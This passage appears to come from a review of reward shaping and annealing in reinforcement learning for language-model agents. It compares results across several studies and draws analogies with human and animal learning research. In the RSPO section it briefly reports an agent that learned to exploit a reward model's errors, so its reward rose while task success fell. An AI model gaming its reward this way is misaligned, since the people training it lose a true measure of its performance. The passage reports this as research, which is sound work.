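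Wu and colleagues focus on the largest model, whose accuracy fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training on the dense reward. They attribute the drop to overfitting, arguing that very detailed rewards tie the agent too closely to the format of travel planning. But the sparse reward, which has no such detail, also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%. The semi-sparse reward gave the highest accuracy at two model sizes and the second highest at the third, so accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with reward density. Differences between single training runs may explain some of this pattern.

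### Planner-R1, where the curriculum began

STAR's curriculum comes from *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at LinkedIn. They also used TravelPlanner and the same three levels of reward, but ran every experiment five times. Their Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, were not fine-tuned on successful attempts. The models had to write the itinerary in a strict data format, and any formatting error reduced the reward to zero.

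Each run lasted 500 updates. Under the curriculum, the smaller model trained for 100 updates on the dense reward, 300 on the semi-sparse and 100 on the sparse. The larger model, which had done well on the sparse reward, trained on the three rewards for 50, 350 and 100 updates. The table gives average success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Curriculum |
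|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 0.0% | 27.1 ± 12.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.6% | 42.3 ± 8.0% | 44.1 ± 9.4% | 44.3 ± 14.1% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |

With the smaller model, the curriculum scored 12.8 points lower than the constant dense reward, although their intervals overlap slightly. The middle stage is a likely cause, since three of the five runs that used only the semi-sparse reward collapsed. The early dense stage helped, because all five runs that used only the sparse reward ended at zero, while the curriculum runs averaged 27.1% after their final 100 updates on that reward. With the larger model, the curriculum had the highest average, but Zhu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences.

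With longer training on the constant dense reward, peak success reached 56.4% for the smaller model (3,000 updates) and 56.9% for the larger (2,000 updates). The smaller model was therefore far from its limit at 500 updates, so the comparison at that point measures how fast each reward works more than how good an agent it can produce. Training with the curriculum was not extended.

Zhu and colleagues argue that all three levels of reward have the same best policy. This is true if the agent can satisfy every request, since a successful itinerary earns full marks on every component. It can be false for a weaker agent, because partial credit for failed itineraries can give a higher average reward to a policy that succeeds less often.

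### The case for outcome rewards alone

Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards only seem inadequate because of how designers usually train with them. Besides signal starvation, they blame *policy drift*. A simulated environment offers a limited number of tasks, so the agent practises the same ones many times, and its behaviour can narrow until it stops exploring. Their protocol, CANOPY, tackles the two problems together:

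- To find more successes, it samples 32 rollouts per task and keeps the hardest tasks, which some earlier studies removed.
- To limit drift, it penalises movement away from the original model and uses each batch of rollouts for a single update. It also gives every token the agent writes equal weight, so that tokens in long attempts count as much as those in short ones.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 90 updates on 90 AppWorld tasks. On the standard test, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. When they raised the limits on turns and text at test time, it reached 83.2%, compared with 32.4% for the untrained model. A single submission to the public leaderboard scored 86.9%, which put it first in February 2026. On a harder test that includes unfamiliar apps, the submission scored 67.6%.

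Pu and colleagues then retrained the agent six times with one change each.

| Change to the protocol | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Short and long attempts weighted equally | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for leaving the original model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
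| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Partial credit made the least difference, which supports the view that an agent doesn't need dense rewards if it explores enough. This result doesn't show that dense rewards are harmful, since each variant had one training run and Pu and colleagues call the 1.8-point loss suggestive. They did not test annealing.

The effect of group size is also uncertain. Training with 8 rollouts per task used a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the 16.4-point loss partly reflects less experience. Pu and colleagues say the most important missing check is a comparison with equal computation. There was also no run that combined 8 rollouts per task with partial credit. If that agent came close to 79.5%, dense rewards could replace large groups and require much less computation. The full protocol used 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU-hours.

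Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, fell to 0.038 by the end of training, compared with 0.217 in the full protocol. This also matters for annealing, because an agent needs randomness in its choices to abandon a habit when its guidance ends.

Pu and colleagues applied the same principles to software repair, where a 9-billion-parameter model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Their reward depended on more than the outcome, since a patch that failed its tests earned 0 but an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch earned −0.2. When every rollout in a group fails, this small constant penalty can still rank the attempts, and GRPO's normalisation then scales up the difference so that it affects training as much as a larger one would.

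### Exploring with dense rewards and learning from outcomes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, keep the dense reward out of the final agent's training altogether. Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, uses a temporary copy of the agent to find useful attempts:

1. The copy trains on dense rewards for three updates.
2. It then attempts a batch of tasks. The system replaces the dense rewards on these rollouts with outcome rewards and stores them.
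3. The main agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates. Seven-eighths of its data comes from its own new rollouts and one-eighth from the stored ones, with preference for those that scored highest.
4. The system empties the store, makes a new copy of the main agent and repeats the cycle.

The third step needs an adjustment because another policy produced the stored rollouts. GRPO and PPO normally limit how far each action's probability can move from its value in the policy that generated the data. For stored rollouts, RSPO centres this limit on the main agent's current probability instead, so that it doesn't discard useful data just because the two policies differ.

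In RSPO, as in PIES, guidance affects what the agent experiences but not the values it learns. Unlike PIES, RSPO never fades the guidance. It makes a new copy after every three updates so that distortions don't build up in it.

Liu and colleagues tested RSPO on ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also calculates advantages for individual turns. The table shows the average success rate over three training runs.

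| Model size (parameters) and algorithm | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, RSPO | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
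| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

RSPO did better in all twelve comparisons, which is more convincing than any single gap because standard deviations between runs were as high as 7.8 points. The average gain fell from 6.9 points for the smaller model to 3.2 for the larger one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the larger model producing a wider range of successful attempts on its own.

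RSPO also used more computation. The main agent received as many updates as the ordinary agent, with as much data per update, but the copy needed its own rollouts and updates. Based on the published settings, each cycle takes 896 rollouts, compared with 384 for three ordinary GRPO updates.

In a control experiment that largely addresses this concern, Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. On WebShop, this control scored 64.1%, about the same as ordinary GRPO and 6.5 points below full RSPO. The extra rollouts therefore seem to help only when dense rewards guide them, although the 6.5-point gap is less than two standard errors with three runs each.

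Liu and colleagues tested whether the dense and outcome rewards agree by training an agent on WebShop with the dense reward alone. As in SPA-RL, this reward came from a reward model trained to divide an attempt's outcome among its steps. The average dense reward rose steadily, but actual success rose at first and then fell, so the agent had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Success was 66.4% when the copy trained on dense rewards for three updates and 61.7% when it trained for five or ten, the same as for ordinary GRPO in that test. Adding a lot of random noise to the dense reward lowered success to 60.9%. These results fit the idea that RSPO needs brief guidance of reasonable quality, but the evidence is weak. Each score corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 128, which suggests a single test of 128 tasks with a standard error of about 4 points.

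Liu and colleagues' results with RSPO show that dense rewards can improve exploration without entering the final objective. They did not compare RSPO with an annealed reward or with a constant mixture of dense and outcome rewards, so their results do not show that it works better than an annealing schedule.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size does not explain the results well. In STAR, the curriculum did best with the smaller models, while in *Planner-R1* it did best with the larger one. At nearly matching sizes of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the constant dense reward beat the curriculum in both studies. Hu and colleagues, whose reward measures progress in repairing data, report that its advantage over a sparse reward grew when they moved from a 9-billion-parameter model to one with 27 billion. If larger models needed less guidance, one would expect that advantage to shrink.

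The models' starting competence explains more, especially about the results with the sparse reward. The 7-billion-parameter model in STAR already succeeded on 19.7% of requests before reinforcement learning. If all requests were equally hard, 83% of its groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Planner-R1* started at zero, so its groups gave no signal and it learned nothing from the sparse reward. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 0.6%, which gives a signal in about 5% of groups, or roughly one group every one or two updates. That was enough for it to reach 44.3%.

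CANOPY's starting model succeeded on 22.8% of AppWorld tasks, so its results don't show that outcome rewards can train an agent that almost never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that when models very rarely solved programming puzzles at first, using a dense reward for the first 100 updates made later training on a sparse reward faster and steadier. This result supports starting with a dense reward, but the comparison was with a sparse reward throughout, not a constant dense reward.

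The quality of a dense reward affects whether the designer needs to remove it. In TravelPlanner, every successful itinerary earns the same total, so there is little reason to anneal the dense reward. The same is true of Li and Shi's credit for theorem proving. By contrast, the learned scorer in RSPO can keep rewarding an agent for getting worse at the task. TIRESRAG-R1 also relied on a language model's judgments, and lowering the dense reward's weight late in training scored slightly higher than keeping it constant.

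Even an accurate dense reward may speed up training without improving the final result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests passed with one for passing them all. Partial credit helped early in training, but by the end, models trained with either reward solved nearly the same problems. Partial credit gave slightly better results when the model had a single attempt, and worse results when it had many attempts and needed only one success. If final results are this close, a comparison of schedules that stops early may simply favour the one that keeps the dense reward longest.

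Exploration can also affect success more than the choice of reward. With the smallest model in STAR, the four rewards produced success rates within 4.8 points of each other. Replacing GRPO with ARPO, which starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain, raised success with the semi-sparse reward from 30.1% to 37.5%. Even without a schedule, this combination beat the curriculum. ARPO did not improve the two larger models.

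The studies also differ on hard tasks. With the curriculum, Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests, compared with 49.9% when trained on a mixture of difficulties. In CANOPY, removing the hardest tasks lowered success. The results are not directly comparable because CANOPY mixed hard tasks with easier ones, but its use of 32 rollouts per task instead of 8 would also make hard tasks more useful. A schedule that helps with 8 rollouts may therefore be unnecessary with 32.

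### What a fair test would hold constant

A test of annealing needs at least four versions of the same agent: one with the outcome reward alone, one with a constant dense reward at full weight, one with a constant dense reward at the schedule's average weight, and one with the annealing schedule. Without the third version, the schedule could outperform the full-weight version simply because full weight was too high. The three versions with a dense reward should use the same one, and all four should have the same starting model, tasks, learning algorithm, group size and tuning effort.

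The versions should use the same total number of rollouts or amount of computation, including any used to train a scorer or search for a schedule. Matching only the number of updates can leave a large difference in rollouts. RSPO was compared at equal updates of the main agent but used more than twice as many rollouts, and discarding tied groups can also require extra rollouts that the update count doesn't include. All versions should train until the slower methods level off, with results reported throughout training.

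The environment has to be equally reliable for every reward version being compared. Pu and colleagues report that runs similar to theirs stalled near 47% until they fixed faults in the software running the simulated apps. Comparable runs then reached 73–74%. That increase is about twice the largest gap between the curriculum and the constant dense reward in the two TravelPlanner studies (12.8 points).

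The comparison should score each version by task reward on the same held-out tasks, either at a fixed update or using the same rule to choose a saved model. If the rule can choose a model saved before the schedule ends, the comparison should also report the score of the model saved at the end, since only that model has completed the schedule.

Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) come close to this design in *DHRCL*, for models that write code. They compared a constant sum of four rewards, a schedule with fixed stages and a schedule that moves to the next stage when validation scores stop improving. The rewards, optimiser, number of rollouts and training budget were the same for all three. They ran each version with three random seeds and compared scores problem by problem, which reduces noise from differences in difficulty. Their final stage still rewards similarity to a reference solution, so the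 experiment tests shifting emphasis among the rewards more than returning to the task reward alone.

Three seeds are too few to detect differences of the size seen in agent experiments, unless results vary very little between runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each version, or 64 runs for four versions. One GRPO run of the 3-billion-parameter model in STAR took 176 GPU-hours, so 64 runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, roughly four times as many as the single main CANOPY run.

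## Gradual withdrawal of help in human and animal learning

Controlled evidence on annealing is limited, so researchers sometimes justify temporary guidance by analogy with human learning. Liu and colleagues, for instance, motivate RSPO by noting that people facing a distant reward often set themselves nearer ones. Reward shaping is named after a method the psychologist B. F. Skinner used to train animals. But the analogy treats several different practices as one, and some of the classic experiments behind them have not held up well.

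### Standards, help and difficulty

In Skinner's method of shaping, the trainer gradually raises the standard for a reward. Lumen Learning's psychology lesson *Reinforcement* defines shaping as "rewarding successive approximations of a target behavior". The trainer has to start with approximations because a reward can strengthen only what the animal already does in some form. *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011) describes a 1980 experiment in which Eckerman and colleagues taught pigeons to peck within a small target area by starting with a large one and gradually shrinking it.

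Suppose a pigeon's pecks scatter around the centre of a target with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction. About 86% of its pecks land within 10 cm of the centre, 39% within 5 cm and 2% within 1 cm. If the trainer rewards only pecks within 1 cm, the bird has very little to learn from. The trainer can keep rewards frequent throughout by starting with a limit of 10 cm and tightening it as the pecks become more accurate.

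In *scaffolding*, a tutor takes over the parts of a task that a child cannot yet manage and hands them back as the child improves. Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of a tutor who helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 blocks. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six functions of this help, including simplifying the task, demonstrating a solution, holding the child's interest and controlling frustration.

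A *curriculum* makes the tasks themselves harder, as when pupils learn addition before multiplication. Researchers often call this shaping too. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, a teaching program chooses each task based on the learner's past successes and failures. The best strategies balance reinforcement against extinction, the gradual loss of behaviour that no longer earns a reward.

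| Practice | What changes | Closest method in agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Skinner's shaping | Which behaviour earns a reward | Switching from partial credit to an outcome reward |
| Scaffolding | How much help the learner gets during an attempt | Fading hints in the agent's prompt |
| Curriculum | Which task the learner attempts | Moving from easy tasks to hard ones |

Gradually reducing the weight on a shaping reward is most similar to Skinner's shaping, because both change what earns a reward. It resembles scaffolding mainly in that both withdraw help over time. A tutor who points to the right block makes the child more likely to succeed on that attempt, whereas a shaping reward affects only later attempts, after the training algorithm has updated the policy.

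Annealing also differs from Skinner's method in that even early training can favour success over a near miss. An agent that trains on R + wF receives the task reward for success from the start. In Skinner's method, a peck 9 cm from the centre earns as much as a perfect one when the limit is 10 cm.

### More help after failure, less after success

Wood (2002), in *The Why?*, divides a tutor's help into five levels:

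1. general encouragement or feedback, such as "You have a go"
2. a specific spoken hint
3. a hint combined with pointing
4. preparing the next step, so that the child only has to choose between two options
5. demonstrating the step

If the child fails, the tutor immediately gives more help, and if the child succeeds with help, the tutor gives less the next time. This schedule adapts to each move by one child, while the weight on process rewards in most agent training depends on average success over many attempts.

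Wood considers timing a serious problem, because a tutor can't know in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. Every commercial tutoring program that Wood found waited for a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts before helping. Wood's own software helped only when the learner asked, but children who know less are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it.

In 1978 Wood, Wood and Middleton tested the rule on 32 children, eight in each of four groups. One group received help adjusted to success and failure. The others received demonstrations, spoken instructions or a mixture of the two. Children in the first group later did much better at building the pyramid alone. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives the reported effects as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, even the smallest of these would put the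 average child in the first group ahead of about 99.9% of the children in a comparison group. Such large effects are rare in education, and with only eight children per group, the measured difference can easily be larger than the true one.

*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and a preregistered analysis. Adjusted help brought no benefit when the children worked alone. The tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, so poor tutoring does not explain the different result. According to Hendrick, the other three groups scored about the same as those in the original study. The eight children who received adjusted help in 1978 were unusually active and attempted the task far more often, possibly by chance.

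Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* reports Smit's view that scaffolding can still work, but that its timing and amount are more complicated than the rule implies. Smit also told Hendrick that some three-year-olds may have been unable to stay attentive with a tutor. All four groups received help and then lost it for the final test, so the experiment does not show whether withdrawing help is better than keeping it. It does count against one simple rule for adjusting help, which is much like the rules designers use to set a shaping weight from an agent's success.

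### Less feedback during motor practice

Experiments on motor skills test something closer to a fixed schedule. A learner practises a movement and, after some attempts, is told how large the error was. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) describes the *guidance hypothesis*, which predicts that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but leads to worse learning than less frequent feedback. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1986) suggests from six experiments that learners come to rely on frequent feedback and fail to learn features of the task that they need when the feedback stops.

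Winstein and Schmidt tested a fading schedule in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990). Participants practised moving a lever in a set pattern. One group received feedback after every attempt, while the other received it often at first and less often later, averaging 50% of attempts. The second group performed better in a test without feedback a day later. In another experiment, the delayed test included feedback, and fading was still at least as effective.

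However, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) point out that another experiment in the same paper found no harm from constant feedback. They list several other studies that did not find the predicted reversal between practice and later tests.

The fading group also received half as much feedback in total, so the benefit could have come from receiving less feedback rather than from the gradual reduction. A study that compares an annealed reward only with a constant reward at full weight has the same problem. Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)* compared fading with evenly spaced feedback in a task that required people to time a response. Later performance was best with evenly spaced feedback on 30% of attempts, so the benefit in that experiment did not come from fading.

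Reducing feedback doesn't always help. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) found that frequent feedback improved learning of slalom movements on a ski simulator, a more complex skill than moving a lever. In *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, reducing feedback had a negligible effect on golf putting. If frequent feedback mainly harms lasting learning, as the guidance hypothesis holds, its disadvantage should grow between an immediate test and one a day later. The preregistered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found no significant change between the two tests, which also weakens the hypothesis.

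Patterson (2011) notes in *Decreasing the proportion of self control trials during the acquisition period* that learners who control their own feedback tend to ask for it often at first and less later. This pattern resembles annealing, but the schedule a learner prefers isn't necessarily the most effective one.

### Worked examples that lose their steps

The evidence for fading is better in mathematics and science teaching. Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues (2002), in *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, gave students a complete worked example, then examples with more and more steps missing, and finally a whole problem to solve. Other students alternated between complete examples and whole problems, which is the traditional method. In one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments, fading improved performance on problems similar to those the students had practised. The benefit for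 less similar problems was less certain.

Students made fewer mistakes during practice with fading, which partly explained the improvement. Removing the last step of the solution first also worked better. Students then start by finishing a nearly complete solution, much as an agent can start some attempts one step from the goal.

Help can also become harmful as a learner improves. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to program industrial equipment. Beginners learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but the advantage disappeared with experience and eventually reversed. Kalyuga and others later named this the *expertise reversal effect*, which they explain by the limits of working memory. An example saves a beginner from a difficult search for the solution, but an experienced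 learner has to spend effort reconciling the example with what they already know.

The expertise reversal effect supports timing help according to the learner's competence. Salden, Aleven and colleagues compared software that faded worked examples on a fixed schedule with software that adapted the fading to each student in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (2010). Students with adaptive fading performed best on delayed tests in both a laboratory study and a classroom study.

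A similar pattern appeared in *Guide, Then Let Go*, where a teacher model helped a student model that was far behind it and held back one that was ahead. The stronger student was held back because it was learning to imitate a weaker policy, whereas Kalyuga's examples interfered with learning even though they were correct. An accurate shaping reward doesn't burden an agent in the way those examples burdened learners, because the agent doesn't have to read it. Li and Shi's progress credit for theorem proving did no apparent harm when it stayed at full weight.

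### Expected rewards and children's interest in drawing

According to the *overjustification* hypothesis, a reward may also reduce a person's interest in an activity they already enjoy. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett tested this in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They selected 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and asked each to draw for a few minutes. Some children knew in advance that they would get a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon, others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing.

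| Group | Children | Free time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Surprise certificate | 18 | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

Children who had expected the certificate drew about half as much as the others. Later researchers disagreed about how widely this result applies. Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that expected, tangible rewards do. In their analysis, such rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. Praise increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations.

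In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied that rewards do this harm only when the activity is interesting and the reward is tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. They also found that rewards can increase interest in dull activities. The two sides therefore largely agree about conditions like those in the nursery school, but not about how far results from those conditions apply to rewards in general.

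The experiment has no clear counterpart in agent training. Two groups of children did the same thing and received the same certificate, and only their expectations differed. GRPO would calculate the same update in both cases, because it uses the reward a rollout received and not what the agent had been told about that reward.

Forbes and colleagues' agents played worse after their exploration bonus faded. Their very sparse task reward is enough to explain the decline without overjustification.

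### A network trained in steps

Krueger and Dayan (2009) directly connect animal training with machine learning in *Flexible shaping*. They trained a neural network on a memory task called 12-AX, in which the network receives a stream of digits and letters and has to give one of two responses to each. The target is an X straight after an A if the most recent digit was 1, or a Y straight after a B if it was 2. The network must therefore remember the digit for a long time and the letter for one step. Krueger's thesis describes the experiments in more detail.

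The stepwise training had seven stages. In the first four, the network practised remembering the digit while the longest gap between digits grew from 12 symbols to 60. The next two covered remembering an A and remembering a B, and the last was the full task. Other networks practised the full task from the start. The table shows the average training time in epochs of about 150 symbols each.

| Training | Preparatory stages | Full task | Total |
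|---|---|---|---|
| Full task from the start | 0 | 186 | 186 |
| In steps, with separate memory for each skill | 74 | 39 | 113 |
| In steps, with all memory shared | Not reported | 235 | More than 235 |

Krueger and Dayan added a new block of memory for each new skill and temporarily switched off the earlier ones, then switched on all the blocks for the full task. Training in steps this way reduced the total time by 39%. When every block stayed active throughout, learning was slower with the preparatory stages than without them. The network tended to overwrite one skill while learning the next, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Doubling the number of memory blocks reduced the time on the full task only to 210 epochs.

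The experiment supports early guidance, but it tests a curriculum rather than a falling shaping weight. The network learned from the correct response to every symbol, so there was no sparse reward to supplement. The main lesson for agent training is that an easy start helps only if the learner retains what it learned from it. Krueger also gave the 12-AX task to people, who could learn it in a single session. The same preparatory stages could improve their average final performance.

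Hocker (2024) describes a later example based on how rats were trained. The final task required a network to decide how long to wait for an offered reward. The network first practised simpler "kindergarten" tasks, such as remembering information and counting elapsed time, then went through stages taken from the rats' training. Neuroscience News reports that networks trained this way learned faster than those trained by existing methods. The kindergarten tasks remained part of the training objective during the final stage, so the faster learning did not depend on removing them.

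### How far the analogy goes

The guidance hypothesis depends on people using feedback as information. Someone who hears that a movement was too slow can speed up on the next attempt, and may never learn to judge the speed without being told. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the policy, but the policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. Removing a shaping reward then takes away no information the agent was using to choose its actions.

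Agents can become dependent on help that appears in their input, such as hints in a prompt, worked examples or a progress score displayed after each turn. An agent that always trains with a hint may learn a policy that works only with the hint. Fading the help is a sensible precaution in these cases, which resemble scaffolding much more closely than a shaping reward does.

People also know that help is temporary. A pupil who expects an exam without notes can practise without them beforehand. An agent normally has no information about the annealing schedule, and each update reinforces whatever behaviour gets more reward at the current weight, even if that weight is about to fall. People also have their own motives, such as curiosity or a wish to please the tutor, which can keep them working when rewards stop. Half the functions of scaffolding on the Delaware list concern interest, persistence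 and frustration, which don't have to be managed when annealing a shaping weight.

The argument for early guidance doesn't depend on any of these human traits, since pigeons and agents both need rewards they can reach at the start. The argument for timing the withdrawal of help by the learner's competence also applies to agents, but the failed replication of the scaffolding experiment shows that putting this sensible principle into practice still requires a well-chosen rule.

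Habits can also outlast the rewards that formed them. In 1982 Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less often afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Such habits are harder to produce in people. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people's behaviour less sensitive to the value of its outcome.

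An agent can similarly keep looping after its bonus has gone, but for a different reason. An animal that stops receiving food for a response usually varies its behaviour and eventually gives up the response, a process called extinction. Trainers use that variation to find the next approximation of the target behaviour, which they then reward. GRPO does not extinguish behaviour in this way, because it makes no update when all the rollouts in a group go equally unrewarded.
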